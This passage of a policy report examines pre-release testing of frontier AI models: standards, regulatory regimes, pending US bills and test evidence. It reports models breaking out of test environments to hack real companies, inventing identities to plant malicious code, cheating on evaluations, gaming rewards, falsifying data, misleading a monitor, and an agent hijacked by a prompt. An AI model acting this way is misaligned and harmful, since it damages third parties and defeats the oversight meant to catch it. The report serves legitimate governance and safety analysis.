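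Feffer and colleagues think red-teaming has some value. In all six exercises, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Feffer and colleagues want organisers to answer a standard list of questions at each stage. Questions before the exercise include which version of the model is under test and how much risk is acceptable. Questions during it cover the testers' time, computing power and access. Afterwards, organisers should say who will see the report, who must fix the problems and how anyone will check the fixes.

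Standards bodies have since started to fill the gap:

- ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, issued a general specification on testing AI systems in November 2025, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*. A specification devoted to red-teaming, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, has been in preparation since April 2025. It is meant to define terms and give guidance on planning and running an exercise.
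- NIST published a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and defences against them on 9 November 2026, Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026). Comments close on 18 December.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced models, has drafted guidance on benchmarks. According to Executive Gov, it recommends that evaluators report confidence intervals and avoid claims that go beyond what a benchmark measures.
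- CAISI, under a new name that refers to "super intelligence", joined two US security agencies in October 2026 to issue *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices cover accidents during training and testing, and include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down and notifying the government.

These documents offer vocabulary and guidance, but a company can follow them and still test too little. A fixed pass mark might not help much, because attackers would keep improving after it was set. CAISI staff who helped run a red-teaming competition with Gray Swan, a security start-up, call AI security evaluation a "continuously moving target", according to NIST. But a standard could require developers to state which version they tested, what access the testers had, how many hours they spent and how many attempts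 they made. Readers need those facts to judge how much a clean result proves.

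## How governments require or arrange testing before release

The EU and China already require developers to test some models, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. The US federal government relies on voluntary agreements with developers, while members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from private audits to a licence for each new model. These arrangements differ in who tests the model, at what stage, with what access and against what standard, and in who can stop a release if the result is bad.

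### The EU's test before release and powers after it

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Providers must evaluate these models with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

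Article 55 does not require an outside tester, a minimum number of hours or a particular result. The more detailed Code of Practice requires the companies that signed it to assess a model before release and give their testers enough time, computing power and access, which can include a version of the model with fewer safeguards. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or they searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

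Each signatory sets its own limit on acceptable risk in its safety framework, and may release a model only if it judges the remaining risk to be within that limit. The AI Office does not approve models in advance, and a signatory's full report can arrive after the release, so officials may not read the details of a serious weakness until customers are already using the model.

The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the provider has complied or if there is a systemic risk to investigate. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or to its source code. If the evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk, and can restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. A recall can work for a chatbot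 on the developer's own servers but cannot retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so for an openly released model only the developer's own tests come early enough.

### China's pass marks

In China, officials take part in testing before a service launches. Article 17 of the country's Interim Measures on generative AI requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any provider whose public-facing service could sway opinion or mobilise people. The provider tests the model itself or hires someone to do it, then applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials receive test accounts and test the model with their own questions before the national office decides whether to register it. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year.

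Unlike the EU, China also has a numerical standard. It is in the cybersecurity standards committee's non-binding document on basic security requirements, which providers use to prepare their applications. Under this standard, providers write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, draw at least 1,000 at random and show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. It must refuse no more than 5% of a sample it should answer, which prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

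A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. The test is a reasonably precise measure of behaviour on questions like those in the bank. If 930 answers out of 1,000 are acceptable, the true rate is probably between 91% and 95%. But the provider writes the bank, and random draws from it are a poor imitation of an attacker who keeps trying until something works. The listed risks also mostly concern content, such as threats to state power, discrimination, and violations of privacy or commercial law, so a chatbot could meet every pass mark and still be very good at breaking into computer networks.

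The regulator can stop a launch by refusing to register the service, which gives it a stronger position than the Commission. But its reach is narrower, because a developer can use a new model internally or offer it only abroad without this assessment.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. The bill became law in July. *Illinois imposes transparency and safety standards on frontier AI* (2026), a notice from the compliance news service GRIP, calls it the strongest AI accountability and safety framework in the country. The law applies from 2027, and yearly audits of large developers begin in 2028.

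The audit takes place once a year, but the danger arises with each release. A developer that launched a model every two months would launch six between audits. An auditor could still catch a company that had skipped promised tests. An auditor who could question staff and read records might also have settled the dispute between OpenAI and the Midas Project over GPT-5.3-Codex, though perhaps months after the model went on sale. The first audits will show whether auditors examine the models themselves or mostly the paperwork.

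### Voluntary access in Washington

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of the largest AI models to give the Commerce Department the results of their red-team tests and describe what they had done about any problems the tests found. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. The order did not let the department block a model. In September 2024 the department proposed rules for collecting the information every quarter, but it had not made them final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

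The government's testing body continued after the order ended. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year it tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 with its British counterpart. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing. Under such an agreement, government staff can test a model that nobody else outside the company has seen, but the developer decides whether to delay the launch because of the results.

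In its first year, the Trump administration concentrated on removing obstacles for AI companies. CSIS traces this through the AI Action Plan of July 2025, an executive order that December and the White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026, all of which put winning the race with China first. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, was a partial change of course. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency, NIST and other bodies to set up a voluntary framework, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before release, and coordinate with it on early access for trusted partners to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The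 period before release therefore serves partly to give defenders time to prepare. A power company, for example, could find and fix flaws in its software before criminals get the model.

Thirty days is short for a thorough test. METR's study of a single question at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, and a government team would need six or seven full-time people to match that effort in 30 days. If five developers each released a model every two months, two or three models would be under test at any time, and the government would need about 16 people even if the releases were evenly spaced. These figures are only a rough guide, because METR was reviewing evidence, not testing a model. The developer may also keep changing the model during testing, so the results could be out of date by launch.

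The administration has not published the framework that followed. It has some good reasons for secrecy, since a developer could train a model to pass a published test and criminals could exploit a list of known weaknesses. Those reasons do not justify withholding who runs the tests, how long they last or what happens after a bad result. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has called federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

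The framework may also be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. The June order does not give the government power to require this approval. If developers still wait for the government's consent, they are obeying a rule that outsiders cannot read and that a company would find hard to challenge in court.

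The arrangements in place, including the Illinois audits still to come, compare as follows:

| | EU | China | Illinois | US federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 55 of the AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Article 17 of the Interim Measures | SB 315 | CAISI agreements and Executive Order 14409 |
| Status | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Binding since August 2023 | Audits begin in 2028 | Voluntary |
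| Who tests | The provider, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the Commission can test too | The provider or a firm it hires, then officials | An independent auditor | Government staff |
| When | Before release and afterwards | Before the public launch | Once a year | Before release, for up to 30 days under the order |
| Access | The provider decides for its testers; the Commission can demand more | Test accounts for officials | Depends on the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to give |
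| Standard | The provider's own limits on risk | Numerical pass marks, mostly for content | The developer's safety duties | Unpublished |
| Who can stop a release | The provider beforehand; the Commission can restrict or recall a model | The regulator | The audit is not a condition of release | The developer, at least formally |

### Private auditors and emergency orders

Two days after Trump signed the June order, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan attributed her support to the announcement of what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do in cybersecurity.

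The draft would formally establish CAISI within the Commerce Department, according to the section-by-section summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. That would make CAISI harder to abolish, because an agency that exists only by administrative decision can be ended the same way. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would have CAISI evaluate American and foreign systems and support red-teaming, but the security standards it helped to write would be voluntary.

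Licensed private auditors, called "independent verification organizations", would carry out mandatory reviews. They would check whether a developer had obeyed the Act and judge whether its safety framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, which goes further than checking whether the company follows its own procedures.

The draft counts safeguards as adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a developer expects a model to bring $20 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe at 1%. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the model fails. No red-team exercise can distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, so the verdict would depend largely on who chose the number. The developer also collects much of the benefit,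 even though most of the possible victims have no connection to it.

The draft's definition of "deploy" also has a gap, because it covers making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying but not a company's internal use of the model. A law that required testing only before deployment would therefore not cover the months of internal use.

Critics thought the draft was too weak and also too hard on the states, whose laws on model development it would have overridden for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan and Obernolte rewrote the frontier provisions as the FRONTIER Act and introduced it in July with four colleagues, so the bill had three sponsors from each party. It has been with the House Energy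 and Commerce Committee since then, according to *US HB9925* (2026) on the bill tracker LegiScan.

The July bill added a power for the Commerce Secretary to issue an emergency order against a dangerous model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The Secretary would bear the burden of justifying the order, and the developer could ask a court to review it. Penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, compared with a maximum of $1 million in Illinois for an entire first violation.

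In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent auditing of AI, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date. Purser praised the auditing provisions but still wanted changes. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill left the initial decision to release a high-risk model to a company with a strong incentive to release it. The government could halt the model only after noticing the danger and proving its case.

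Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of three serious proposals now before Congress. It would let the government block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards and would still rely on private verification organisations. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking.

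### Government testers and licences

The SAFE AI Act would have the government do more of the testing. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft about two weeks later. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

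Evaluators based at a developer's offices can see early versions of a model, ask engineers about recent changes and test again after a fix, while a visiting team with a 30-day window can do little of this. But evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their view of what is normal, a familiar problem in bank supervision. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although developers would worry about them taking confidential information to competitors.

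Under the draft, CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities, or how much computing power and other resources the company uses to develop them, and could require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which models build their successors without people. Tests of finished models cannot replace these limits, because the danger lies partly in how quickly the next model arrives. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, which would give them a financial reason to test well even where the standards were out of date.

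Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to obtain a licence before releasing an advanced model, with private verification organisations doing the testing. When a model's safety is uncertain, a licensing system keeps it off the market until the developer has satisfied the regulator, whereas an emergency power allows it to go on sale unless the government shows that it is dangerous. Since a clean test result cannot prove that a model is safe, the regulator would have to decide how much testing is enough, and a very cautious one might approve almost nothing.

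An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in the Senate in 2025. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department could ask for code, training data and weights, far more than the voluntary agreements guarantee. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that had cooperated fully could still release a model that did badly.

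These four bills differ most in who tests and in what happens by default:

| | Who would test | Standard | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Private verification organisations | No binding federal safety standard | The government, if a model is dangerous |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the company | Set by the government | The Commerce Secretary |
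| MONITOR Act | Private verification organisations | Conditions for approval | The regulator, by withholding approval |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Participation, with no pass mark | The law itself, until the developer takes part |

The choice between private and government testers depends partly on the size of the industry. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would need a new profession of licensed assessors. In comments on another proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, and that a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private market. Private assessors could probably match developers' salaries more easily than a government could, but an assessor chosen and paid by the developer would have a reason to be lenient.

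The proposal the institute was discussing required a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. This would protect developers from indefinite delays, but if CAISI lacked the staff or budget to finish on time, developers would only have to wait for the deadline to pass before releasing their models without a completed evaluation.

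Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a narrower bill that would have given the government 45 days of access to models, compared with 30 under Trump's order. He sought to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip a full debate if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported on 1 October that Warner would keep trying.

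### Reasons for and against a mandatory test

Supporters drew their most concrete argument from the summer's incidents, in which models escaped from test environments. In the press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out and hack other companies' systems. Maloy gives a more modest reason in the same release, that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before a system goes into wide use. Maloy also likes that the bill would leave room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

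On 16 September, ARI (2026) and more than a dozen other groups, from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked for binding government standards and for independent audits of models before companies deploy them, internally or to customers. They called the companies' recent promises a step forward, but said these reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". This is a sound objection to the CAISI agreements, because a developer is most likely to limit access when it has something to hide or a rival is about to launch, which is when outside testing would be most useful.

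Senator Schiff makes a related argument about competition between developers in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026). He welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can make all companies accept them. He compares the alternative to social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves.

OpenAI asked for mandatory rules in September 2026. Hashim and colleagues reported that its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called in early December for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". OpenAI's request is weak evidence about which rule would be best, because a developer can support mandatory rules out of self-interest. A company that spends an extra month testing loses a month to any rival that does not, so it can prefer a rule that delays everyone equally. A large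 company can also absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one, and a federal law could spare it from following several state laws.

A company can sincerely support mandatory rules and still propose a version that leaves the decisions with the company. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model, and that it could forestall stronger rules later.

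Opponents of mandatory testing think its drawbacks are more certain than its benefits. The Trump administration's main concern has been that burdensome rules would help China catch up, and Trump remained opposed to regulation in mid-September, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Cruz has long favoured light regulation, and in 2025 he proposed letting AI companies apply for exemptions from federal rules. A month's delay to a model that helps doctors or network defenders leaves them without that help for a month, while a competitor abroad may not have to wait.

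The China argument is weaker against testing than against some other rules, because China makes providers pass an assessment before they offer a chatbot to its public. A short, well-staffed test would also take much less time than an open-ended licensing process. Opponents have a stronger point about political misuse. A Commerce Secretary who can block a model for being dangerous could also threaten to block one whose answers embarrass the president. An unpublished framework provides neither court review nor a burden of proof on the government. The July version of the FRONTIER Act includes both, which would limit misuse but also slow action in a real emergency.

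Many senators in both parties accept some kind of federal power over AI. On 14 September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported that negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. A day later, Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. But the bipartisan talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, then set out six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for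 Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

Like the TRAIN Act, these bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after enactment. Even if the new Congress passed the draft in its first month, those measures would not apply until summer 2028.

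## What mandated and voluntary testing has changed

The case for requiring developers to test their models before release depends on tests finding serious faults in time to fix them, results predicting how a model will behave in real use, and bad results changing what companies do. Almost all the public evidence comes from voluntary testing, because Illinois has not begun its audits and the authorities in China and the EU do not publish the test results companies submit. Hiring software and banking, where governments have required tests for longer, give a better idea of what a legal duty adds.

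### Whether tests find serious faults

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the most detailed results. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, which would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%, but even 7% would be useful to an attacker who can keep trying.

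AISI found behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that was closer to a fault than to a danger a developer can plan for, such as skill at hacking. Testing the model, which was released in September 2026, AISI set it difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model took malicious actions outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. It invented identities to deceive the developers of simulated open-source projects, made useful contributions to win their trust, and wrote malicious code for the projects. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the model took such actions in only 2 of 500 runs.

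OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes two security holes that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a web browser for its user. CAISI combined them with a prompt that hijacked the agent, and could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI closed the holes within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the holes in the version already on sale, which is a reason to keep testing after release.

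Flaws are harder to fix once a developer has published a model's weights, as DeepSeek does. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models CAISI tested.

Testers also find that models cheat. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes models that searched the internet for a puzzle's solution or attacked the computer running the test. All five models tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. The true rates of cheating may be higher, because AISI used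 another model to search the records and it may have missed some cases.

In early December 2026 Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which counts how often models cheat across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

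These companies had already released their models, so the developers of the worst performers had either not run a similar test or had run one and accepted the result. Outsiders can't tell which. A duty to test would help if the developers hadn't tested, but if they had tested and accepted the result, the rules would need to limit what a company may release.

### Whether results predict real use

In biology, scores on computer tests can be compared unusually directly with results in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Access to the models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many tests the novices using models came close to human experts or beat them. A developer with only these figures might conclude that its model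 would greatly help an amateur trying to make a biological weapon.

Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this kind of help in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone, on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic material. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, and the difference was not statistically significant. The low completion rates in both groups suggest that doing the lab work is harder than reading the right instructions.

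The trial could not rule out that AI helps amateurs, because only nine people completed the core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now far behind the best. But the trial is good evidence that a computer-based score can greatly overstate the practical help a model gives.

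Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. Anthropic (2026) examined four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during hacking exercises, and conceded that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. After the incidents it built one and easily reproduced the fault. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

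After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also built a test based on the incident, giving models nearly impossible hacking tasks alongside tempting systems that were off limits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the incident, went after those systems in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Astra took malicious actions in 12% of AISI's runs, which used different targets and instructions. A developer that had run only its own test would have believed the problem solved. Claude Fable 5.2's rate varied similarly, from 4.1% across Gray Swan's scenarios to 34% in the single environment that peralice built to tempt it.

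A model's cheating rate depends on the situation in which it is tested. The rate is also less certain if the model recognizes the test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, tested GPT-6 Astra for three days and found that it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo warned that the low rate was not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing was brief and the model often mentioned being in a test.

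Tests built from real work can give more representative results. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, and had each model continue from the same point with simulated tools. It flagged seriously unwanted behaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When another model had to pick the real record from pairs of one real and one simulated, it chose Astra's simulated record 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected of a perfect imitation. This test is probably a better guide to ordinary use than an artificial puzzle, at least for programming inside OpenAI. But it covers only situations that staff have already met, and the break-ins happened in unusual ones.

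### Whether results change decisions

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, wrote that the company had planned to release the model in October as a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Its low score for cheating in Gray Swan's tests is consistent with OpenAI having used the time to fix the problem, but outsiders would need a score for GPT-6.1 on the same scenarios to be sure.

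Testing has also changed how companies train models. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was learning to game its rewards, partly by writing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" in its code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier version of the model. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month while staff checked them, and it flagged more than 10% as faulty. But some staff had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

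The release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September is mixed evidence on whether testing changes what companies do. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and launch to strengthen safeguards, after concluding that it might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI then confirmed that the model had reached that level and released it anyway, at first limiting its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security company Irregular, found that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, though not to fully hardened ones. AISI had seen the simulated attacks on open-source projects. OpenAI's own tests also found that the model's written reasoning had become less useful for catching misbehaviour, and that the model could underperform on a test without being caught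 when instructed to do so.

OpenAI judged the risk acceptable because it had added safeguards and because GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its limits. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in a set of hacking jailbreaks, for example, compared with 59% for Sol. New monitors would also track its tool use and could stop suspicious activity. These would be good reasons to prefer Astra if the two models were equally capable, but Astra is a much better hacker. If a new model misbehaves half as often but does three times as much damage each time, the expected harm rises by 50%. A company that checks only whether each model behaves better than the last could approve a series of releases while the total risk grows.

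#### What a voluntary decision proves

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that testing before release can reveal a problem serious enough for a company to give up a launch, and it weakens the claim that commercial pressure always wins. But it is one decision by one company, made when a bad launch would have been especially damaging. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, California's attorney general was investigating, and Congress was debating whether to let the government block models. The threat of regulation may have had some of the effect that supporters expect from regulation itself.

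The public also hears about only some of the decisions. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. Outsiders can't count the models that managers released even though staff wanted to hold them back, so they can't calculate how often bad results stop a launch.

A legal duty to test matters most for a company that would otherwise skip the tests or ignore the results, and OpenAI's decision is little evidence of how such a company would behave. A duty like the EU's, which requires testing but sets no pass mark, would not have forced OpenAI to cancel the launch. A mandatory test with a weak standard could even have made the launch easier to defend, because OpenAI could have said that the model had passed.

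On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses rewards. This is still only a proposal, but it would put the decision much earlier than most laws do.

### When the test does the damage

Testing caused some of the most serious AI incidents of 2026. To measure how well a model can hack, testers often turn off its safeguards and tell it to attack a target. The test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems or does not attack them.

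Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the July break-in. The intrusion began with a malicious dataset that exploited Hugging Face's data-processing software, and the models then moved through the company's internal systems. They took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. At first, Hugging Face knew that an AI system had attacked it but not which model was responsible.

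OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. In all four incidents it found, an outside company's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told it had no access. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems in January, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 records, missed the case, and the company did not find out until August.

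Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and a report in *The Indian Express*.

Government testers made similar mistakes. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July exercise in which AISI ran seven models 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on. In 10 runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, the model tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no evidence of lasting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

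Some of these exercises gave models a reason to look elsewhere. AISI had misconfigured some of its instructions, so that the model wrongly believed the task had no permitted solution. But it also broke the rules in runs where it had everything it needed, so faulty instructions are only part of the explanation. AISI and Anthropic have proposed safeguards that correspond closely to what went wrong:

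| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| Internet access left open by mistake, or granted without enough thought | No access by default, a specific reason for any exception, and a check before every evaluation |
| A model finds an unknown flaw in a sealed environment | Stronger isolation, and a supervised trial in which the model tries to escape, ideally inside a second sealed environment |
| The task is impossible as set | Confirm first that a permitted solution exists |
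| The instructions do not say what is off limits | State the permitted targets, and write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" |
| Staff discover the problem afterwards | Live monitoring that can stop a run |

In AISI's later test of GPT-6 Astra, a more explicit ban cut unauthorised behaviour from 12% of runs to 0.4%, which supports giving clearer instructions but not relying on them alone. Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a separate monitor that reviewed written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case. The model's argument that everything was simulated was persuasive enough to mislead the monitor.

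These safeguards limit what tests can show. An isolated model cannot use everything a real attacker could, so the test may understate its abilities. Clear warnings about what is off limits may also hide how the model behaves when a careless customer omits them. Testers can study that in a simulation, as AISI later did with Astra, although a model that identifies its setting as a likely simulation may behave differently.

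A law that gives more outsiders access to models without safeguards would therefore also need to regulate the testers. At present, developers set their own rules for testers. After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and resumed them only with partners that accepted its new practices. That was a reasonable precaution, but it also means the company being tested decides who may test it and when. If a regulator set the conditions instead, a developer could not tighten them to keep out an inconvenient tester.

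### Mandatory audits in New York City

New York City has the closest thing to an experiment with compulsory AI audits. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring or promotion tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants.

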